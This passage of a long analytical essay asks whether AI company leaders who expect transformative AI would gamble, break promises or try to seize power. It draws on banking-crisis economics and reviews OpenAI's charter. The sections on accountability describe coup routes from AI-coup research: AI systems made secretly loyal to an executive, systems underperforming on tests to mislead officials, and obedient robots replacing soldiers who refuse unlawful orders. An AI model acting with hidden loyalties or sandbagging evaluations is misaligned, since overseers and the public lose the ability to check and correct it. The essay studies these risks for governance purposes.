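The bigger difference is that a retiring chief executive leaves behind a company, a successor, a labour market and a court system, whereas a founder who expects transformative AI soon may think that the company's ordinary future will end while they are still running it. That would be like the partnership closing. Younger colleagues would have no free year to wait for, nobody would want to buy the name, and career concerns would lose their force because there would be no next job to win. All of this depends on the founder's belief, as in the earlier calculation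 with k, the chance that transformative AI puts a leader beyond later reward and punishment.

Colleagues who don't share that belief still have careers and savings to protect, so they have reason to object if the founder starts treating the company's reputation as expendable. Whether they can stop the founder depends on how much power the founder has. In Liu and Liu's data, the powerful chief executives were the ones who cut R&D as they neared departure, and a founder who controls the board is in a stronger position than most of those executives.

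The 60 chief executives who had bad news in mid-career are probably the best comparison because, like AI company leaders, they were still in post and often knew before anyone else. They spent less on the long term and returned money to shareholders. An AI company in the same position might drop research that would take five years to pay off, including safety research. Outsiders would find this hard to interpret, because cancelling a slow project is sensible if AI systems will soon do five years of research in one, just as some of the 60 companies' cuts seem to have been sensible. We can also infer little from these executives' restraint about what they would have done if they had a decisive move available, because none of them did.

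In Brazil, losing the prospect of re-election raised mayors' theft from about 5.5% of the audited money to 7.4%. Mayors in their last term therefore left most of the money alone, and most of the theft would have happened even if they could have run again. A final term seems to change the average officeholder's behavior only moderately. For a decisive move, however, the average matters much less than the few people at the extreme.

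Concern for their place in history could restrain founders when nothing else does, because that judgment comes after the final period and they can care about it even after leaving office. But it restrains only founders who expect free people to write the history. It can also have the opposite effect. The oil executives who may have been thinking of their legacy took bigger risks as they neared departure, and a founder who believed rivals were about to misuse transformative AI could imagine that future generations would thank whoever seized control first.

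## Gambling for resurrection by those about to lose

A chief executive who retires on schedule keeps a pension, a good name and often a seat on the board, so they could still lose a lot by being reckless in their last year. Someone who is about to lose everything has much less reason to be careful. If only a large win would save them, they may take a bet that is bad on average, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

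### The owners' arithmetic

Suppose a firm has assets of 80 and owes its lenders 100. If it closes now, the lenders get 80 and the owners get nothing. The owners could instead put everything into a venture that has a 20% chance of leaving the firm with 150 and otherwise leaves it with 40.

| | Firm's assets | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Bet succeeds (20%) | 150 | 100 | 50 |
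| Bet fails (80%) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average with the bet | 62 | 52 | 10 |

The bet destroys 18 on average, but the owners gain 10 because the lenders lose 28.

This result depends on limited liability, the rule that owners can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If they had to pay those debts, closing now would cost them 20 and the bet would cost them 38 on average, so they would close. With limited liability, they have no standing left to protect and nothing further to lose, so any chance of success is enough to meet the attempt condition for a decisive move.

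Owners may start to gamble while the firm can still pay its debts. The bet above adds 70 or loses 40, and the firm owes 100. With assets of 140, the owners would have 40 without the bet and an average of 22 with it, so they would refuse it. With assets of 110, they would have 10 without it and an average of 16 with it, so they would take it. They start to prefer the bet once assets fall below 117.5.

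Michael Jensen and William Meckling published an early model of this conflict between owners and lenders in 1976. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) reviews the work that followed, including Stewart Myers's 1977 finding that owners of a heavily indebted firm may also turn down good investments. If the owners of the firm with assets of 80 put in 10 of their own money and this raised its assets to 95, the project would make a profit of 5, but the lenders would receive all 95. An AI company in this position might likewise neglect safety work because most of the benefit would go to other people.

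Lenders can foresee this and charge more for their loans, so owners would like to promise restraint before they borrow. Some accept covenants, which are loan terms that limit what the firm may do, and others try to build a reputation for treating lenders well.

### Leaders who can only lose once

Dismissal can be the most a leader has to lose, much as limited liability caps owners' losses. If the board will certainly dismiss a chief executive whose product is late, that person loses nothing more if a rushed release goes wrong.

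The prospect of prison can work in the same way. Suppose a leader has committed a fraud that is about to come out and will mean ten years in prison. A further deception has a 20% chance of keeping it hidden, but adds one year to the sentence if it fails. Trying it cuts the leader's expected sentence from 10 years to 8.8, so the deception is worth trying. The added penalty would have to exceed two and a half years to deter them.

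The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Citizens know less than their leader about how a war is going, and they can't be sure how much risk the leader is willing to take. They can discourage reckless wars by removing leaders who lose them. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives the leader a reason to fight on, because a settlement would mean losing office and a longer war might still be won. If the longer war is lost, many more people die, but the leader's penalty is still only removal from office.

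Threatening to dismiss a leader can therefore deter misconduct, but can also encourage a gamble once misconduct has occurred. The dangerous period begins when the leader thinks dismissal is nearly certain and ends when they lose the power to act.

### Savings and loans

The best-known examples come from American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent the money to home buyers, mostly at fixed interest rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned.

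At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured their deposits held only $6.3 billion. Regulators let them stay open in the hope that interest rates would fall. They also relaxed accounting rules and reduced the capital required of thrifts, while new laws let thrifts make riskier investments. Because the government insured their deposits, even a hopeless thrift could attract money by offering a high interest rate.

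Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, count 1,043 thrifts that the authorities closed or otherwise dealt with between 1986 and 1995. They put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. The total is about six times the estimate for 1983, although the two figures aren't in the same year's dollars.

Many economists explained the thrifts' behavior as gambling for resurrection. Akerlof and Romer (1993) argued in *Looting* that this couldn't explain how the worst thrifts behaved. A gambler wants the bet to pay off sometimes, so has a reason to check that borrowers might repay. Some thrifts didn't even ask borrowers for an application.

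Suppose a thrift is worth 10, but lax accounting lets its owner take out 15 in dividends. The owner does better to take the 15 and leave the government with the unpaid debts. From then on the owner doesn't care whether the thrift's loans are good, as long as they produce profits on paper. At Empire Savings and Loan in Texas, developers and thrift owners sold land back and forth at rising prices, which helped a friendly appraiser justify loans for more than the land was worth. The loans included money to pay their own interest, so they looked healthy for years. Empire eventually paid finder's fees to anyone who brought in a new "developer".

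Akerlof and Romer added up the cost of the thrifts where investigators had the strongest evidence of fraud and got $54 billion, which they call an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. They also cite Benjamin Esty's finding that 26.8% of thrifts with shareholders failed between 1983 and 1988, against 8.1% of mutual thrifts, which legally belonged to their depositors. The difference is good evidence that owners' incentives mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the damage was looting, because shareholders could profit from gambling too.

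A gambler would much rather the business survived, whereas a looter profits from its failure, like the darknet operators who ran off with their users' money. A looter may therefore take the money while the business is still healthy.

### Iceland's last year

*The Rise, the Fall, and the Resurrection of Iceland* (Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson, 2017) reports that Iceland's banking system grew from about the size of the country's annual output in 1998 to nine times that in 2008. In August 2007 the international credit crisis cut off much of the funding for the three large banks, Kaupthing, Landsbanki and Glitnir. They needed to shrink and build up cash in foreign currencies.

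*Gambling for resurrection in Iceland* (Baldursson and Portes, 2013) uses a parliamentary commission's findings to show that Iceland's three largest banks refinanced the struggling investments of their own shareholders and other big borrowers. Glitnir's loans to companies connected with its controlling shareholder rose from about 40% of the bank's capital in September 2007 to 85% the following March. Kaupthing propped up its share price, and in its last four months it made more than 60% of all purchases of its own stock on the Icelandic exchange. All three collapsed on successive days in October 2008.

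Baldursson and Portes think the banks might well have survived if their managers had acted promptly in 2007, but the owners had borrowed so much themselves that they might not have survived. This gave the owners a reason to prefer a gamble that put the banks at risk.

The evidence for gambling has some weaknesses. Lending fell by 5% to 10% in early 2008, and Glitnir seems to have tried to shrink throughout that year. Lending to owners is also a good way to get money out of a doomed bank, so some of what looks like gambling may have been looting. Since all three banks failed in the same small country, we can't compare them with similar banks that had less to fear.

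Outsiders saw very little of this at the time. In November 2007, Baldursson and Portes themselves called the banks' expansion abroad a "remarkable success story", relying on published accounts that hid the problems.

### Distressed firms that played safe

Studies of larger groups of companies often find the opposite. Ben-David and colleagues examined American commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, using quarterly reports from 15,915 banks in the first period and 8,131 in the second. They called a bank distressed if it ranked in the bottom tenth on both capital and a measure of how large a loss it could absorb.

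Over the following year, these banks raised their capital by about 0.8% of assets outside a crisis, and by less during one. They closed branches, cut staff and dividends, and sold new shares. Their bad loans became a smaller share of the total, and they lent less to their own executives. If they had gambled, they would have borrowed more and taken more risk.

To check whether gamblers had failed quickly and dropped out of the data, Ben-David and colleagues looked at one quarter instead of a year, and found much the same. They also looked separately at banks that later failed. Those banks had cut their assets and staff too, but their losses used up their capital faster than they could replace it. A high debt ratio just before failure is therefore poor evidence of a gamble.

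Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found similar caution among oil and gas companies, whose risk-taking is unusually easy to observe. A company can drill an exploratory well in unproven ground, or a development well where it already knows there is oil. Exploratory wells are nearly six times as likely to be unproductive. Companies shifted towards development wells as they came closer to financial distress.

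Pension funds offer another test, because a struggling company could gamble with the fund and leave employees or an insurer with the losses. Anantharaman and Lee (2014), in *Managerial Risk Taking Incentives and Corporate Pension Policy*, point out that employees who are owed a pension are in much the same position as lenders. Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that companies with weak credit and poorly funded plans held more cash and government debt, while stronger companies held more shares. He found the same pattern within individual companies over time. *Risk shifting in pension investment* revisited the question and argued that a company has reason to gamble only if it is in distress and its plan is severely underfunded. The study found signs of gambling in companies that met both conditions.

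These results make it unlikely that most distressed companies gamble, but they don't show that gambles are rare enough to ignore, since an average can hide a few extreme cases. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that distressed banks might have cut their risks even more without an incentive to gamble. Their sample also leaves out the thrifts, where the worst behaviour of the 1980s took place.

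### When distress leads to a gamble

Supervision explains some of the difference. In Gilje's study, the companies that cut risk most had bank loans, tight covenants and debts due soon. A borrower whose loan is up for renewal next year has a reason to please the lender, who can refuse to renew it. The pension study found less gambling in Britain, where companies with riskier plans pay more for pension insurance.

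The thrifts had much weaker supervision. In 1984 their examiners earned $24,775 on average, against $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts often hired away the good ones. Akerlof and Romer compare the thrifts with savings banks that held similar mortgages but answered to the FDIC, which restricted what weak banks could do. Rescuing the savings banks, which were a quarter of the thrifts' size, cost about $7 billion, so the same approach might have cost about $28 billion for the thrifts. However, the savings banks were also mutuals, and their managers had less to gain from a gamble.

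Supervisors are sometimes willing to allow a gamble. Baldursson and Portes note that most of the Icelandic banks' owners were Icelandic and most of their lenders were foreign. A regulator who cared only about Icelanders might have let the banks gamble even knowing the full risks. A government could likewise let a national AI company gamble if it expected to share the gains while other countries bore much of the danger.

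Whether the owners gamble also depends on how much time they have. Suppose the firm with assets of 80 could earn 10 a year more than it owes in interest. After four years it would have 120, leaving 20 for its owners, twice what the bet is worth to them. They would wait if their lenders gave them four years, but gamble if the lenders wanted their money in one.

A deadline can also make a firm rush rather than gamble. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) studied 69 oil and gas companies and found that those with heavy debts completed projects early, at the expense of long-run returns. They did this most when they were about to renegotiate their loans, apparently to have more to show their lenders. An AI company that needed to raise money could have a similar reason to release a model too early.

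Managers may be less willing to gamble than owners, because a chief executive usually loses the job if the company goes bankrupt and gets only a small part of the winnings if the bet succeeds. An executive who owns much of the company or expects to lose the job anyway has less reason to be cautious. The managers of mutual thrifts had little to gain from a gamble, while a few large shareholders controlled each of the Icelandic banks.

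### Who would gamble in the AI industry

An AI company that is ahead of its rivals, rich and widely trusted would lose a great deal if a gamble failed. The model gives more reason to worry about a company that is falling behind or running out of money, and about any leader who expects to be dismissed or exposed.

A company that loses money every year isn't necessarily in the position of the firm with assets of 80. If investors think it is worth far more than it owes, its owners still have a lot to protect, and it can raise cash by selling shares. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses that would still be worth something if their AI failed. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on AI, so they would be hurt sooner if investors lost confidence. But neither dependence on investors nor heavy spending on data centres is enough to show that any of the four is in distress. We would need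 evidence that its debts were close to its value, or that it was short of cash and couldn't raise more.

A company that isn't short of money can also be desperate if its leader thinks that only the winner of the race will matter. Suppose a trailing company has a 10% chance of building transformative AI first if it is careful. Cutting corners raises that chance to 20% but adds a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Otherwise it comes second. Coming first is worth 100. If coming second is worth 60, being careful is worth 64 on average and cutting corners is worth 50. If coming second is worth nothing, being careful is worth 10 and cutting corners is worth 20, because a disaster leaves the leader no worse off than coming second would.

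However, a trailing company is less able than the leading one to make a decisive move, so its most likely gamble is to rush a release or skip a safety test. Either could do serious harm without giving anyone lasting power.

In other respects AI companies resemble the cases that went wrong. Outsiders can see less of their inner workings than bank examiners can see of a bank's. Short timelines leave little time for gradual recovery. Founders and many employees own shares, so the people making the decisions would profit from a successful gamble, as in the thrifts with shareholders.

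Limited liability can distort even a healthy company's choices if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a company is worth 500, and releasing a model would add 20 to its value but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the public 10,000. The expected harm is 100, but the company can't pay out more than it has, so its owners' expected loss is only about 5 and the release looks like a good deal to them. This distortion is separate from gambling for resurrection and applies equally in the middle of a long and profitable relationship.

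The most dangerous case would be a leader who is about to be removed or prosecuted while their company is ahead in AI. Such a person might have access to the most powerful systems and, for a few days or weeks, nothing to lose by using them. The company's sound finances would not reduce this danger, because a board or prosecutor can ruin a leader whose company is doing well.

Leaders may also misjudge how desperate their situation is. A columnist predicted that Anthropic would not survive its dispute with the Pentagon, but it did. A chief executive who believed such a forecast might take a terrible risk to prevent a collapse that was not going to happen.

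## Whether anyone can still reward or punish after transformative AI

How much a leader's reputation matters near transformative AI depends heavily on k, the chance that its arrival puts the leader beyond reward or punishment. To estimate k, we need to know who could still reward or punish the leader afterward.

The prospect of a partner's reward or punishment restrains a leader only if the partner will still exist, learn what the leader did, have the means to respond, and still want to. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is only 41%.

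Leaders have many partners, though. If seven partners each had that 41% chance of keeping their power to reward or punish a leader, and their fates were independent, the chance that all seven would lose it would be only 2.5%. But a single event might take that power from all of them. If there is a 30% chance that a leader gains an army of obedient robots strong enough to defy everyone else, k is at least 30%, however many partners the leader has.

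### The partners one by one

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace human workers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Some AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

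Employees would probably be the first to lose their leverage over a company's leader. A company now needs its researchers, who know what it is doing and can resign or talk to the press. Once AI systems can do the research, the leader could dismiss the researchers, and nobody inside the company would be left to notice a betrayal.

Courts and regulators would probably still exist, but they might not find out what a company's leader had done. Forethought describes a chief executive who orders the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation does the same to the one after. These systems could deliberately do badly on tests so that officials would underestimate them. A court that did discover the plot would still need someone to carry out its orders. Human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful commands, which has long been a check on power,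 but robots built to obey one person would not.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that immunity rules already often protect officials and the state after they break the law. A leader whose AI project became part of the government might therefore escape legal liability without having to defy the courts.

If the courts could no longer restrain a leader, customers and investors might also find it harder to punish that leader. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib, a legal scholar, says that reputation matters a lot in the economy but builds on law. Groups that manage without law tend to be small, close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly.

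Suppliers would probably keep their leverage for longer, because chip factories and power stations are hard to replace. A leader will need other companies until robots can do most physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A chipmaker that stops deliveries can weaken a leader over several years, but it can't stop a move that takes weeks, because the chips already installed will keep working.

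Rival developers are the partners most likely to catch a leader in time, because they have similar AI systems and understand what a competitor could do with them. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to the best AI. But by April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and their leads to grow once AI does the research. If a rival is three months behind when the leading company's progress becomes ten times faster, the leading company will make what used to be two and a half years of progress in the three months the rival needs to catch up to that point.

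Foreign states with nuclear weapons would be the hardest partners to disarm. Forethought thinks very rapid progress might let one country dominate all the others, and whoever seized that country could then effectively control the world. If that didn't happen, foreign states would notice a seizure of power and could respond, but they might not want to. A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack on itself, but it is unlikely to risk its cities to restore another country's constitution, and governments often trade with dictators.

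The public can refuse to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana that left so many parts of society dissatisfied that the country returned to a more democratic government. The new rulers needed those people for the country to function. Davidson warns that with sufficiently powerful AI, rulers may be able to replace anyone who refuses.

AI systems might themselves be able to punish a leader. They would know what the leader had done, because they would have done much of the work, and they could refuse to continue. Whether they would refuse depends on their training, which the leader may control. Even a small share of systems loyal to the leader could be enough to defeat this check. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a crisis.

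### Why people with the means to resist may not

Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the claim starts to look true. A minority of the army can win this way even when most soldiers prefer the old government, because finding out what the others think is dangerous.

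Suppose an officer who resists gains 1 if the resistance wins and loses 9 if it fails. The officer will resist only if the chance of winning is at least 90%, however much they hate the coup.

Partners' desire to punish a leader depends partly on whether they expect punishment to work, so beliefs about whether a leader can still be punished could be self-fulfilling. If officials, soldiers and rivals all believe that nobody can constrain the owner of transformative AI, few of them will try. But the leader will struggle to find anyone to help with a decisive move if they all expect it to fail.

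### Would the winner keep an old promise?

Even if no partner could still reward or punish a leader, the leader might keep earlier promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, examine a similar bargain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It. A young AI that people can still shut down promises to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a wonderful future for humanity if they let it grow into a superintelligence.

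Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would break this promise. By the time it had to keep the promise, nobody could punish it for refusing, and it probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. They compare it to European powers that made treaties with Native Americans and then drove them off the land once the tribes could no longer resist. They write that the Europeans saw themselves as "on the last round of the game".

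The point about punishment applies equally to a human who commands a superintelligence and has nothing to fear from anyone. The point about values is weaker for humans, because people have a sense of honour. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this sense of honour as an evolutionary shortcut. The benefits of a good reputation come so far in the future that evolution could not easily produce people who kept promises only when it benefited them, so it produced a general dislike of cheating instead. That dislike can last into a final round, which may help explain why some players in Mao and colleagues' experiment almost never defected first.

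But people often act dishonourably when they are much stronger than the other side or regard it as foreign. The East India Company helped Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal, and soon afterwards effectively ruled it itself. Yudkowsky and Soares add that many other rulers generously rewarded their supporters, including foreign ones. A human winner's behaviour would therefore be much harder to predict than their argument about AI suggests.

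A human leader might also lose little by keeping some promises. Suppose every doubling of wealth makes a leader equally better off, and the leader's wealth grows a millionfold, or about 20 doublings. Giving away half the fortune would undo only one of them. For an AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, the second half of its resources would be worth as much as the first. This is a reason to hope that a human winner would share wealth, but much less reason to expect them to share power, because a ruler who submits to courts and elections again can lose everything else too.

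Even if some leaders would keep their word, their partners can't tell in advance which ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car, where a buyer who can't tell working cars from broken ones may have to turn down an honest seller. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, designed simple programs that read each other's code and cooperate only when they can prove that the other will too. Nobody can read a leader's mind like that, and leaders may not be able to predict their own future behavior either. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made when they were four, and someone who has held absolute power for ten years may feel the same about promises they made before they had it.

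### Taking a little every year

Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that an AI might not steal from people even if it cared nothing for them. In the model, an AI wants zinc that people own so it can make paperclips. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than from the theft itself, the AI trades with them.

Thompson then makes the AI too powerful to punish. If people can move to the territory of a rival AI that steals less, the first AI will steal less too, to keep them from leaving. If there is no rival, the AI still has a reason to leave people enough that they go on producing. Call what it gets by taking everything now S, what it gets in each later period after that s, and what it gets in every period from a moderate tax T. With discount factor d, it prefers the tax when

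d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

In this example, S is 10 and T is 6.

| What the AI gets per period after taking everything (s) | Lowest d at which it prefers the tax |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 7 | None |

The rows differ in how much the ruler loses when people are ruined and stop producing. A human ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 would choose the tax in the first two rows and take everything in the others. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. He também assumes that s is always below T. But if robots could do the work, s could be higher than T, as in the last row, and even a very patient ruler would then take everything.

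In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. It can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet, so people produce only enough for themselves until the AI pays in advance. If a trade is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI will pay as long as it values a delivery next period at 75% or more of one today. Thompson adapted this idea from a model of how people in west central Africa dealt with bandits before colonial rule.

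Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave it, and the AI is impatient. This gives some reassurance about life under a selfish ruler who still needs people, although Thompson accepts that such a ruler might enslave them. It does not make a leader less likely to try to become that ruler, because being able to tax a productive population for decades increases the gain from a successful decisive move.

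### One attack or thousands of trades

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask when a capable AI would prefer trade to an attack. In their model, if people or the AI attack while the other side is peaceful, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Any attack ends the game. A trade under an enforceable contract earns each side only 3, but they can trade again afterwards. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than 5,000.

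They therefore propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. A contract between both sides not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts. As Salib said on AXRP, "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" A contract to exchange computing power for a new vaccine is different, because the courts are still there if somebody breaks it.

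The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting, which can make any number of trades insufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. Endless trades are worth more than 5,000 in total only if each trade is worth at least 99.94% as much as the one before. For a player who discounts the future by 5% a year, one trade a day is worth about 21,000 in total, but one a week is worth only about 3,000. Even with daily trades, attacking becomes the better choice if the yearly chance of the relationship ending is above about 15%.

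Each side must also trust the other somewhat, because a player who trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If endless trade is worth 6,000, trading is better only when the other side is at least 50% likely to trade too.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument works only if the game has no fixed end. In the interview, Salib accepted that peace would unravel at once if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether people will still have something to offer in trade.

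Salib thinks they could, even if AI becomes better than people at everything. He gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who charges $2,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would need an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because she can earn $1,000 in that half hour. An AI with more valuable things to do might hire people for the same reason. But the example shows only that hiring Betty is better for Alice than doing the work herself, not that hiring people would be worth more to an AI than taking the land and energy they live on.

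The model is about AI, but a leader with an obedient AI workforce would face much the same choice between trading with people and taking what they have. There is some evidence that the strong often choose trade. Salib points out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without meaningful military resistance, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. But other countries and American voters could punish the United States for seizing those resources, so the example doesn't show what it would do if nobody could punish it.

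### Agreements that AI agents might break

Companies or countries might want to agree in advance on how to behave after transformative AI. Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, has argued that such agreements would be hard to trust if AI agents were willing to break the law for their owners.

Suppose two AI companies are considering a deal to meet common safety standards and split the profits from advanced AI, so that neither has to race. The first company worries that the second will tell its AI to make its shareholders as rich as possible. The AI could secretly set up other businesses that pay those shareholders directly, so that the first company can't claim a share. It might also fabricate evidence or bribe a judge. The first company expects this and refuses the deal, even if the second is sincere.

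O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only AI agents that refuse to break the law, instruct those agents to treat the agreement as binding, and let a neutral inspector check them. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that are loyal to their owners but not bound by law "AI henchmen". They argue that agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should be legally required to be loyal only within the law. Such a requirement would also help partners pass the third test, because officials could no longer get unlawful orders carried out just by replacing human staff with AI.

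*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states, whose AI agents would refuse any action that broke a chosen treaty. It lists the difficulty of ensuring that promises to share AI's benefits remain enforced among the main obstacles to international agreements. If the agents kept working as designed, a state's promise would no longer depend on others' ability to punish the state later for breaking it.

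A leader could still retrain or replace the agents, or get the law changed. An inspection before transformative AI can't rule this out, so someone has to be able to keep inspecting afterwards. The idea of law-following AI is also at an early stage. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "plausibly desirable".

The same problem exists in reverse when people promise to pay AIs later for being safe and useful now, a kind of deal that Nardo (2025) discusses in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*. The AIs would have to trust people to pay after those people already had what they wanted.

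### Longer lives and a larger future

Transformative AI might also give leaders more reason to protect their reputations. Suppose a leader discounts the future by 5% a year, and two of those percentage points reflect the chance of dying. Keeping their good standing would then outweigh a one-time gain worth up to 19 years of that standing. If better medicine removed the risk of death, this limit would rise to 32 years. If instead the economy grew and the value of good standing rose by 3% a year, the limit would be about 45 years. With both changes, it would be more than 1,000 years.

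The prospect of a long life in a rich economy gives leaders more reason to protect their reputations only if they remain accountable. A leader beyond punishment could enjoy both without anyone's approval. A larger future also increases the reward for a decisive move. If the value of good standing, the punishment for failure and the prize for success all grew tenfold, the chance of success needed to make the move worthwhile would stay the same.

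Leaders are less likely to try to take everything if they expect a large share of the gains while remaining accountable. If good standing were worth half as much as taking everything, and the punishment for failure were as large as the value of that standing, an attempt would need a 67% chance of success to be worthwhile. People who already expect to be very rich may gain little from owning everything, but those who want power for its own sake would not be satisfied with a share.

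### What would make the endpoint real

Transformative AI would probably put a leader beyond punishment only if change were too fast for partners to respond, one group were well ahead of everyone else, and that group controlled enough force to defeat any opponents.

If change took ten years instead of one, courts and regulators could hire experts and buy AI systems of their own. The other partners would also have time to notice when employees lost their influence. But slow change is not always safe. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it gradually became authoritarian. Davidson recounts that opponents punished its head of state by jailing him for a time, but he got out, won re-election and ended up an autocrat.

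If several developers have similarly capable AI, a leader can escape accountability only by defeating rivals who have every reason to resist. Even if one leader succeeded, the others would still be accountable. If three leaders each have a one-in-three chance of winning, each has a two-in-three chance of ending up answerable to someone, possibly a rival they have betrayed.

A company with a huge lead in AI may still have no force of its own, and a government with a loyal army could close its data centres. To prevent that, the company's leader would have to win over the army, hack its weapons or secretly build other weapons. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening, so an army might become vulnerable long before it was fully automated. How governments automate their armed forces could therefore affect k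 more than anything that happens inside an AI company.

The three assumptions are likely to be true or false together, because AI that speeds up research could also widen the leading company's advantage and design better weapons. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight if they are independent and one in two if they always occur together. Using the AI Futures Project's lower figure for how soon the technology arrives, a leader's standing outweighs a temptation worth about 17 years of standing if the assumptions are independent, and about 10 years if they always occur together.

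## AI companies' promises as timelines shortened

If the leaders of AI companies already thought the last round was near, we might see it in how their companies treat old promises. OpenAI published its charter in 2018 and Anthropic its first safety policy in 2023, and both companies have since publicly changed their positions. The record is short, but it is public, unlike a leader's estimate of k.

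### What each explanation would lead us to expect

Companies can go back on promises for reasons unrelated to an endpoint. The table compares a final-period effect with two other explanations.

| Cause | When promises weaken | Which promises weaken most | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-period effect | As the leader comes to expect the end soon | Those that partners could enforce only afterwards | Growing secrecy |
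| Competitive pressure | Whenever a rival pulls ahead or drops a promise | Those that bind one company alone | Complaints about rivals |
| Honest revision | When the company learns something new | Those that turned out not to work | Stated reasons, and some cost to the company |

These causes can overlap. A leader who thinks only the winner will matter feels more competitive pressure as the finish gets closer, and an opportunist can always give respectable reasons for breaking a promise. The most useful promises to examine are therefore those that only some of these causes would lead a company to break. Competition gives a company little reason to drop a promise that binds all its rivals equally, and an approaching end gives it little reason to break a promise if customers and employees can punish it right away.

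### OpenAI's promise for the last stage

In its charter, OpenAI worries that the late stages of building AGI could become a race without time for safety. It therefore commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

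That trigger amounts to a chance of about 29% a year. Under the earlier formula, a leader who saw that risk, and was certain that transformative AI ends all accountability, would give up a gain worth at most two years of good standing to protect their reputation. Abandoning the race would probably mean giving up far more than that. The promise therefore applies when leaders have the least reputational reason to keep it, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and shares its values.

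In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI once listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not include the clause. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This promise is weaker because companies can collaborate on safety while still competing, and because Altman does not specify what would trigger the collaboration. He also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but does not explain why the clause is missing.

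OpenAI still has the charter on its website and hasn't formally withdrawn the clause. It also isn't clear that the clause applies yet, because it covers only a rival that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's own leaders spoke of AGI's arrival in September 2026, when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra.

A final-period effect would make a promise about the last stage become less prominent as that stage approaches. Competitive pressure would do the same, because the clause binds only OpenAI. The explanation may also be innocent, since OpenAI wrote the clause when it was a small nonprofit, and competition law might now make it hard for two of the world's largest AI developers to join forces. But Altman did not give that explanation, and an honest revision would normally come with reasons. OpenAI had already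 dropped safety language from its mission statement, as Fortune (2026) reported from a tax filing for 2024, while giving private investors and employees a much larger share of control.

### Anthropic drops its pause

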